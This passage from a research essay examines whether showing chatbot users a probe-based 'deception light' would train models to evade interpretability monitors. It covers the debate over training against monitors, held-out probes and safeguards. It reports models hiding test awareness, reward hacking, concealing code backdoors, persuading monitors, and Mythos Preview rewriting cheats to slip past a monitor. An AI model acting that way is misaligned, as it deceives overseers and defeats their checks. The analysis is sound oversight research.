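This conclusion is more pessimistic than OpenAI's, possibly because a larger share of episodes was exposed (5.1% of episodes for Mythos Preview, against 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking). But Mythos Preview was also far more capable than Opus 4.6, which might have made it better at keeping secrets anyway. In other tests, Mythos Preview did about as well as Claude Opus on a second side task and worse than Opus 4.6 at protecting a secret password in long conversations. Training a version of Mythos Preview without the leaks would settle the question, but it would be expensive.

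The exposure may not have been the main pressure on Claude's reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guessed that Claude models put noticeably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's models do, and that training was largely responsible, but mostly in ways other than the exposure. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, so rewards for answers also act on that thinking. Because the model doesn't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, the effect can carry over to the hidden reasoning. Anthropic raised the same possibility in its April report, saying that this could make the reasoning more "user-friendly" and less likely to reveal secrets.

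This is feedback spillover in a commercial model, and it can happen without any mistake. Users who rate Claude's answers may already be slightly shaping its reasoning, even without seeing probe readings.

Anthropic also starts each new model by training it on transcripts from earlier ones, in a chain that goes back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A company that introduced a deception light and later removed it could have a similar problem, because its next chatbot might learn from the old one's answers.

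### A rough rule for weak pressure

OpenAI's graders mostly ignored the reasoning, and many users would ignore a deception light. The Redwood review of OpenAI's post offers a rough rule for estimating how much a weak signal like this matters when there is a lot of training:

equivalent samples = samples × (SD of the signal's effect on the reward / SD of the whole reward)

SD stands for standard deviation. The result is the number of samples that would have the same effect if the signal alone determined the reward. For example, if the SD of the reasoning's effect on the score is 0.01% of the total SD, then training on 100 million trajectories changes the reasoning about as much as training on 10,000 graded only on their reasoning.

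If a company trained the chatbot on 10 million rated conversations, and the light's effect accounted for 5% of the standard deviation of the ratings, then under the rule the training would act like 500,000 conversations graded on the reading alone. The 10 million and the 5% are invented numbers.

Users would not have to react very strongly for the light to account for 5% of the SD of their ratings. In the earlier example, the light comes on for 179 answers in 10,000, so the reading has an SD of 0.13. If ratings have an SD of one point, the light accounts for 5% of that SD when it lowers a flagged answer's rating by slightly less than 0.4 points on average. If users rate one answer in a thousand, collecting 10 million ratings takes 10 billion answers, or about 20 weeks of ChatGPT at one answer per user per week.

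The 500,000 figure is large compared with those in the published experiments. Cundy and Gleave's labeller made 58,500 comparisons, and the longest run in the research note on feedback spillover had 40,000 episodes. But the models in those experiments were much smaller than a commercial chatbot, and the researchers designed the tasks to reward evasion.

A company could easily underestimate the pressure by using the wrong statistic. If the light's effect has an SD equal to 5% of the SD of ratings, it explains only 0.25% of their variance, because variance is the square of the SD. Reporting the 0.25% would make the effect sound negligible, and multiplying by it would give 25,000 equivalent conversations instead of 500,000.

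### Where the rule breaks down

The reviewer derived the rule from the simplest form of policy gradient training with very small steps, and knew of no strong evidence against it. In that setting, each update is the sum of contributions from each part of the reward, so a part that is a twentieth as large contributes a twentieth as much, and its contributions add up over time.

The worked example from the theory section partly agrees with this, since ten rounds with a 0.3-point light lower the probe's recall as much as one round with a three-point light. But users' preference for convincing lies also affects training in all ten rounds, so the rule predicts the effect on recall but not what kind of model the company would have by then.

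The example also shows that the rule can be too pessimistic when training uses a KL penalty. If the penalty always ties the chatbot to the original model, training eventually settles, and further ratings have no effect. With β = 1, a light that lowers ratings by 0.4 points would reduce recall from 80% to 73%, and recall would stay there whether the company trained on 10 million ratings or 10 billion. The effect accumulates only if each new model becomes the starting point for the next.

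A reward model shifts the calculation the other way, because it averages out most of the noise in the ratings. If noise makes up 90% of the variance, removing it shrinks the SD to about 32% of its original size, and the light's share rises from 5% to as much as 16%. The share would be lower if an answer's wording only partly predicts whether the light came on. The number of samples also changes, to the number of answers the chatbot writes during reinforcement learning. With a million such answers, the equivalent is up to 160,000.

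Some experiments suggest that weak and strong pressure may differ in more than how fast they work, and a linear rule can't describe either of the following results. Wong, Engels and Nanda's models cheated under a weak probe penalty without first learning to evade the probe, and some of Cundy and Gleave's models switched abruptly from honesty to deception as recall fell.

The rule also gives only how strongly the feedback pushes the model, not in which direction. Half a million equivalent conversations could make a chatbot more honest if telling the truth is the easiest way to keep the light off.

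### How a deception light differs

The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic gave graders extra text they could use or ignore. A deception light would give users a verdict on the one property the company wants to monitor, and it could appear beside every rated answer instead of a few per cent of them. It would probably influence each rating more if the user noticed it, but users are less consistent than automated graders.

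The light's influence on training would be harder to detect with the tools that companies have built since these accidents. A scan can check whether a grader's input contains the chain of thought. Redwood Research also suggested altering only the chain of thought in some samples to see if the reward changes. A reward model trained on ratings would pass both checks, because the light influences it only through those ratings. OpenAI could fix its graders by removing the reasoning from their input, but a company that turned off its light would still have the ratings users gave while it was on.

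On the other hand, a probe might hold up better than the chain of thought. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools showed Mythos Preview suspecting it was being tested, without writing this down, in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests. But Anthropic was not training on these readings or showing them to users who rated the model. Nobody knows how much the exposure of the model's reasoning to grading contributed to its leaving the suspicion out.

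Another Anthropic test gives some idea of how much repeated feedback from a monitor can help a model evade it. The company took transcripts in which a model had cheated to earn its reward, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that Anthropic's training monitor would be less likely to notice. When Mythos Preview had only one attempt, detection rates fell, but the monitor still flagged every cheat often enough for it to count as a severe issue. When it had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it got about 40% of the cheats below that threshold. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train against the monitor. User ratings would carry much less information than the monitor's written reasoning, but a popular chatbot would get far more than 50 attempts.

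## The dispute over training on interpretability tools, and safeguards for displays

In February 2026 Goodfire published an essay on using interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to deliberately shape training. It compared ordinary training to an expensive lottery ticket, because developers learn what their choices did only afterwards. Critics replied that this would make the tools researchers use to check models less reliable. That argument is several years old and mostly concerns developers who deliberately include a monitor's output in the reward. A deception light shown to users raises the same problem in a weaker and less noticeable form.

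### The case against

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI safety, wrote in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule that developers should train a model only on its final output, never on how it reached that output or on what an inspection tool shows about the process.

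The argument rests on five premises:

1. The tool reveals misbehaviour today because training has never rewarded the model for evading it.
2. Once the tool's verdicts affect training, a model can score better by behaving well or by misbehaving undetected.
3. With enough training, evasion wins.
4. It doesn't matter by what route the verdicts get into training.
5. The tool is worth more than the good behaviour that training on it would buy.

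Mowshowitz bases his claim that models end up evading their monitors on OpenAI's experiment with penalized reasoning. The model is caught cheating at first, and under a little pressure it learns to stop, because that is easier than fooling the monitor. It learns to fool the monitor when the pressure is strong.

He is just as strict about how pressure reaches a model, and counts any use of a monitor's findings that affects any model, even if no gradient passes through the monitor. He reports that OpenAI's paper lists user feedback among the indirect routes, because users who can see a model's reasoning will partly be rating the reasoning. Fixing the bugs that a monitor finds is another indirect route, since the bugs it can't find remain. OpenAI had no empirical evidence of this effect and left the question for future research.

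On this view, training on feedback from users who see a deception light breaks the rule, because the probe's reading is on the screen when they judge an answer. This applies even though a company could object that it trains only on outputs, since a thumbs-down is a judgement of an answer.

Keeping a tool out of training doesn't guarantee that it works, either. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who worries that people treat not training on the chain of thought as a cure-all, when a clever enough deceptive model could choose not to write its deception down.

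### "Everything we do in model training involves taking some proxy"

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that training on internal readings deserves a special prohibition. His *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) points out that all training pushes a model towards some stand-in for what the developer wants. By convention, developers may train on a model's behaviour but shouldn't train on its chain of thought, and few bother to train on its activations. Nanda sees no fundamental reason for drawing the line there. Using internals may also make some goals easier to specify, such as that a model shouldn't behave well only because it knows someone is watching.

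John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, also puts all proxies in one category but concludes that training on any of them is dangerous. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that he considers human ratings a terrible training signal because they reward bad behaviour that looks good. If he is right, training on users' thumbs-up ratings already causes most of the danger, and showing users probe readings makes it slightly better or worse.

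Nanda also disputes that training against a probe must teach a model to evade it. Training tends to produce whatever behavior scores well most easily, so a probe only has to be harder to evade than honesty is to learn. The experiments with probes as rewards mostly fit this. With a deception light, the danger therefore depends on the request. A chatbot that can repair the user's program has an easy, honest way to earn a thumbs-up. When it can't, every honest answer disappoints the user, so an undetected lie is the answer most likely to earn one.

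He does worry about developers who keep retraining the probe during training, say every 100 steps, because that could teach a model to store information in a form no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed during training, a developer can probably just build a new one afterward. A company that retrains its light for every new model, and keeps showing it to the people who rate that model, would be doing a slower version of what worries him. The evidence so far is less worrying, since new probes still worked almost perfectly in the experiment that updated its probes at every step.

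His reply to the last premise has held up less well. In February 2026 he wrote that he knew of no lie detector he trusted and that audits used interpretability only experimentally, so there was little to lose. By December, Anthropic was running activation-based monitors in production.

One commenter on Nanda's post predicted that passing gradients through a probe will probably break only that probe. Reinforcement learning, which treats the reading as just a number, might instead teach the model to think in ways that don't set off similar probes either. Nanda, who was less worried about training without gradients through the probe, replied that he would rather run the experiment than guess. Training on user ratings is like the commenter's second case. If the commenter is right, showing users a light could make hidden probes fail along with the visible one, even though it pushes on the model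 more gently.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* is closer to Nanda's position, with a "weak current guess" that developers should train on some proxies and perhaps many. Part of its evidence is an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. Training against a monitor that saw only the code led the model to use its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. Training against a monitor that also read the reasoning led the model to use that reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. When the model was trained against both monitors at once, its reasoning no longer helped it.

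This is an argument for showing chatbot users more than a probe reading. If the display also included a line from the activity log, such as "no tests run", users could catch the lie about the tests even when the light stayed off. The log would not help them catch lies that leave no record.

The post also distinguishes punishing a detected lie from using it as a lesson. A developer could ask a language model to describe what went wrong in general terms, turn the description into a principle, and train the chatbot to reason about that principle. This seems less likely to teach evasion than a bare penalty, such as a thumbs-down used as a reward, though the post offers it only as an idea.

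*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), by a LessWrong author writing as williawa, calls training on interpretability the most promising path but also "dangerous territory", because a developer who does it badly could lose the ability to interpret the model without making it any safer.

### Whether the reward can change what the probe reads

Byrnes accepts the case against training language models on interpretability tools, but he defends the practice for a different kind of system. In his simplified account of the human brain, people learn beliefs from prediction errors and desires from rewards. A belief can trigger a reward, which may be negative. For example, someone who learns that a distant friend is suffering feels bad without seeing it happen. But the bad feeling doesn't directly change the belief, so the brain can base rewards on its own beliefs without training itself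 to hide them.

A language model has no such separation, because training on ratings changes the same weights that produce the activations the probe reads. One commenter suggested applying rewards only to the parameters responsible for desires, though nobody knows whether a language model has any.

Reading a frozen copy of the model solves part of the problem, because users' ratings can't change the copy's reading of a given sentence. By Byrnes's criterion, this is an improvement over reading the live model. But as he concedes in a footnote, ratings can still reinforce a lie that the probe happens not to flag.

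### Keeping some measures out of training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks developers should keep at least one measure of alignment, and anything closely resembling it, out of training. Which tools they do train on matters less to him. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, he says the main benefit of an untouched chain of thought is scientific, because researchers can study how a training environment and written rules shape a model's actual thinking.

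He would therefore presumably accept a deception light if the company kept good probes in reserve. But he has also argued, according to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, that developers shouldn't mix feedback on how a model works with feedback on whether it succeeds. When users give a thumbs up or down to a response with a warning light beside it, their rating mixes the two.

In a reply to Nanda that the same post quotes, Bronson Schoen explains why activations are a good check to hold in reserve. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the activations. A developer who trains on the activations has nothing left to check, so if bad behaviour then seems to disappear, it may only be hidden. Schoen also expects companies to use any profitable method until someone proves it causes obfuscation, which puts the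 burden of proof on the wrong side.

Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools. If linear probes stop working, more complex probes might still work, and a probe for one concept may keep working after a probe for another fails. That is plausible, but it assumes that the tools miss different things.

The worked example from the theory section shows how much depends on this. Suppose a displayed probe and a held-out probe each catch 80% of lies. The held-out probe catches 90% of the lies that the displayed one catches, but only 40% of those it misses:

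0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

After one round of training with the light, the displayed probe's recall is 17%, so 83% of the remaining lies are of the kind it misses. The held-out probe's recall becomes

0.17 × 0.9 + 0.83 × 0.4 = 0.485

The held-out probe has lost about 39% of its original recall, although nobody displayed it, trained on it or changed how the model represents anything. Its recall would have stayed at 80% if its errors were independent of the displayed probe's, and fallen to 17% if they were identical. A company should measure a held-out probe's recall on lies that the displayed probe misses, because the overall recall of 80% doesn't show how many of those lies it catches.

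Held-out probes can also fail for reasons unrelated to the display. In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a FAR.AI paper, Taufeeque and colleagues trained models on programming tasks that rewarded cheating. The AUROC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, even when the reward didn't include a probe. General probes trained on the new model also performed poorly, but a new probe trained on examples from the task identified the cheating perfectly. The model still contained the information needed to detect cheating, but finding it required labelled examples of the new behaviour.

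Companies can also spoil a held-out probe by accident. Redwood Research warns that training a model on honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave), or on examples that look like them, may make it better at recognizing tests. A company that measured its held-out probe on staged lies could then get a good result from a model that lies only to real users.

### Is choosing a popular model training or validation?

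Mowshowitz treats selection as a slower form of training. Matt MacDermott, another LessWrong author, thinks the two differ in kind, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarizes his example. In it, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, and a misaligned model needs only a small change in its weights to pass.

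If the developer adds the test to the training objective, misaligned models learn to pass it, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays around 10%. Suppose the developer instead trains models without the test and discards any that fail. Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

Training on a test can still be worthwhile if it improves the models by more than it weakens the test. For an answer that doesn't turn on the light, and ignoring false alarms,

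odds of honesty = (honest answers / lies) × (1 / share of lies the probe misses)

In the worked example, training with the light gives 13.8 × 1.2 and training without it gives 3.3 × 5, both about 16.5. Training with the light makes the model more honest but the probe less informative, and the two changes cancel out for someone looking at an unflagged answer. MacDermott's argument leaves out the gain in honesty because he assumes that evasion is always the nearest way to pass.

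Choosing a model by user approval resembles validation in that neither adjusts the weights. However, MacDermott's developer accepts the first model that passes, while a company running A/B tests keeps the one that users like best. Suppose a model passes if the warning light mostly stays off, and users most like the misaligned models that pass, because those tell pleasant lies without a warning. Honest models that pass come second, and models that fail come last.

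| How the company chooses | Chance that a chosen model that passes is honest |
|---|---|
| Takes the first model that passes | 50% |
| Takes the users' favourite of 8 | 33% |
| Takes the users' favourite of 30 | 6% |

Every row uses the same test and the same candidates. The rows differ because the company searches for the highest score, and the undetected liars score highest. Real candidates also aren't independent draws, because developers build each one partly on what did well in the last comparison. User approval is therefore closer to training than to validation, though each choice provides far less information than a training run.

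User approval could work as validation if the company used it only to reject models that users dislike, and chose among the rest by criteria that the light can't influence.

### Asking for the rating first

One safeguard prevents a probe reading from influencing the user's rating of the same answer. The chatbot shows the answer with rating buttons but hides the reading until the user taps to see it, and the buttons lock once the reading is open.

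The drawback is that a user may run the faulty program or act on the bad advice before seeing the warning. Waiting until the user has rated the answer would be worse, because if users rated answers as rarely as Meta's users gave hearts, 999 answers in 1,000 would never get a reading.

Readings can still affect feedback through memory, because people who often use the display will learn which wording tends to turn on the light and may start to dislike that wording before they check. If this habit had a tenth of the three-point effect in the worked example, it would act like the earlier 0.3-point light, which changes recall little in one round but a lot over ten. Locked buttons also don't stop an earlier warning from making a user like the rest of a conversation less, or stop the user from leaving.

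A company could measure the habit by switching the display off for a random half of its regular users. If their ratings still fell more for answers with high hidden readings than the ratings of people who had never had the display, that would show that the habit exists.

### Leaving out feedback from people who saw the display

If a company excludes feedback from conversations that show the display, that feedback can't train the model to escape its probes. Users may carry habits from those conversations into ones without the display, so excluding their whole accounts is more effective. For example, the company could show the display to 95% of users and train only on ratings from the other 5%. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, that 5% would be 25 million weekly users. A small company might not get enough ratings this way.

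Excluding ratings from users who see the light protects the probe's recall, but it has a bigger drawback than lost data. In the worked example, those ratings make the model much more honest than ratings from users who don't see the light. The company would need another way to avoid rewarding lies, such as basing reward on logs, and should set that up before it launches the display.

The company should exclude feedback from users who could see the display, regardless of what it showed. If it dropped only the ratings of answers that turned on the light, the probe's readings would determine what goes into the training data. The data would keep the good ratings of undetected lies but lose the evidence against detected ones.

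Probe readings can still affect training through routes other than ratings. Retention figures cover all users, including those who see the light. People post screenshots, and the company's own staff and paid raters may use the product at home. Users also ask the chatbot why its light came on, and a later model might train on those conversations. Embarrassing warnings will also reach the engineers, who will fix only the lies that triggered the light.

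Selling the display to business customers first would be an easy way to apply this safeguard, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on those customers' data by default. The companies would still have to exclude from training any feedback these customers choose to send, and customers would still be more likely to renew contracts for models whose warning lights rarely come on.

### Hidden probes, frozen copies and records of exposure

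A held-out probe gives the company a chance to notice when readings have fallen further than misbehaviour, which is the last link in the chain, but it doesn't break any of the links. To be useful, it should differ from the displayed probe in its training examples and the layer it reads. The company also needs a steady supply of verified new lies to test it on, which is the main expense.

If a company rejects a model because of the held-out probe and then tries variants until one passes, it is using the probe to select a model, and the probe is no longer an independent check. The company can limit this by putting a separate team in charge of the probe and checking it only once per release. After a failure, the company could return to an earlier version of the model, change the training, and judge the result with a new probe.

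A frozen copy requires the company to run a second model on every answer, and the chatbot can still learn wording that fools the copy. In the comments under his post, Nanda wrote that developers have already trained on something similar, since a reward model is essentially a language model with a probe on its last layer, and that nothing very bad happened to interpretability. The comparison supports frozen copies more than live probes. A reward model's score is computed from its own activations, so the chatbot can't raise that score by changing how it represents a lie, though chatbots are known to learn to exploit reward models through wording.

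Frozen copies also go out of date. When the company moves to a much more capable model, the old copy may not be capable enough to detect lies in the new model's answers, and the company has to freeze a newer copy that has already been trained on user feedback.

The exclusions work only if the company knows which feedback the display may have influenced. Scanning the reward model's input won't reveal this, because the display leaves no trace in the text. So the product has to label every rating when the user gives it, recording whether that account has ever had the display and which probe was running. This is easy if it starts before launch, but the labels can't be reconstructed for ratings without those records. The labels also don't cover data bought from others or text written by older models that learned from ratings by users who had the display.

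A statistical check can catch some of what the labels miss. The company trains one reward model on ratings from people who saw the display and another on ratings from people who didn't, then has both score the same answers. If the gap between their scores widens as the probe's reading rises, the display has influenced the first model's scores. The same comparison would show whether the supposedly clean training data includes ratings from people who saw the display.

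A large company's best protection seems to be excluding exposed accounts and labelling all feedback from the start, then using a held-out probe to check that this worked. A small company that needs every rating would have to rely on having users rate first and on a frozen copy, which remove less of the pressure.

### A test of the whole loop

All of these judgements depend on a quantity nobody has measured, which is how much a display changes the next model. A company or a university group could measure it as follows:

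1. Randomly give half of the participants the display. Compute the readings for everyone, but hide them from the other half.
2. Let both groups rate answers from the same model, including answers to requests where logs or planted facts reveal whether it lied.
3. Train two copies of that model with the same settings and number of ratings, one on each group's feedback.
4. Give both models new requests and count their lies using the logs and planted facts, without any probe. Then measure the recall of the displayed probe and of a held-out probe at a fixed false-positive rate.
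5. Repeat the process, with each group rating the model that its own feedback produced.

The group without the display is essential because ordinary training on ratings can also increase lying and damage probes. The display's effect can be measured only by comparing the model trained with it to the model trained without it.

Recall alone could mislead. If the light halves the number of lies that the displayed probe flags but doesn't change the number it misses, recall falls even though the model hasn't learned to evade the probe. The researchers therefore also need to count the missed lies.

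| Undetected lies, compared with the no-display model | Displayed probe's recall | Held-out probe's recall | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer | Same | Same | Clear evidence against the worry: the light made the model more honest |
| Same | Lower | Same | The light removed the lies it could catch, and the probe is less useful for finding the rest |
| More | Lower | Same | Evasion of the displayed probe, which a held-out probe can still reveal |
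| More | Lower | Lower | The strongest evidence for the worry |
| Same | Same | Same | No effect on the model, for a reason that the ratings may explain |

In the last case, the researchers should check whether participants with the display rated flagged answers any lower. The result is more reassuring if they did. If they didn't, the display added no training pressure against flagged answers, and a better-designed one might do more harm.

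One round would probably be too short. After one round in the worked example, undetected lies make up 5.6% of answers with the light and 4.6% without it. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 7,600 checked answers from each model. After two rounds the figures are 14.1% and 9.0%, and about 600 checked answers from each would be enough.

Chance differences between training runs are a bigger obstacle than the number of answers. Researchers who used a probe to penalize cheating got different outcomes from identical settings, so a single pair of models would be weak evidence. Six pairs that all differed in the same direction would be reasonably convincing, because luck alone would produce that result only about 3% of the time. Three rounds with six pairs would take 36 training runs, which is affordable for a small open model but probably not for a frontier one.

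The later rounds need some care because they might expose people to a chatbot that has learned to lie. Testing with paid volunteers on invented tasks would be safer than testing with ordinary customers, although volunteers have less at stake and might react to the light differently.

The researchers could find out how any evasion works by also running the trained model's answers through the original model. If the readings are just as low on the original, the evasion comes from changed wording, and a frozen copy would not have helped. If they are higher, the activations have drifted, and a frozen copy would have caught at least some of the lies. A fall in the held-out probe's recall would support the commenter's expectation that reinforcement learning would spoil many probes at once, particularly if, before training, that probe had done well on the lies the displayed probe missed.
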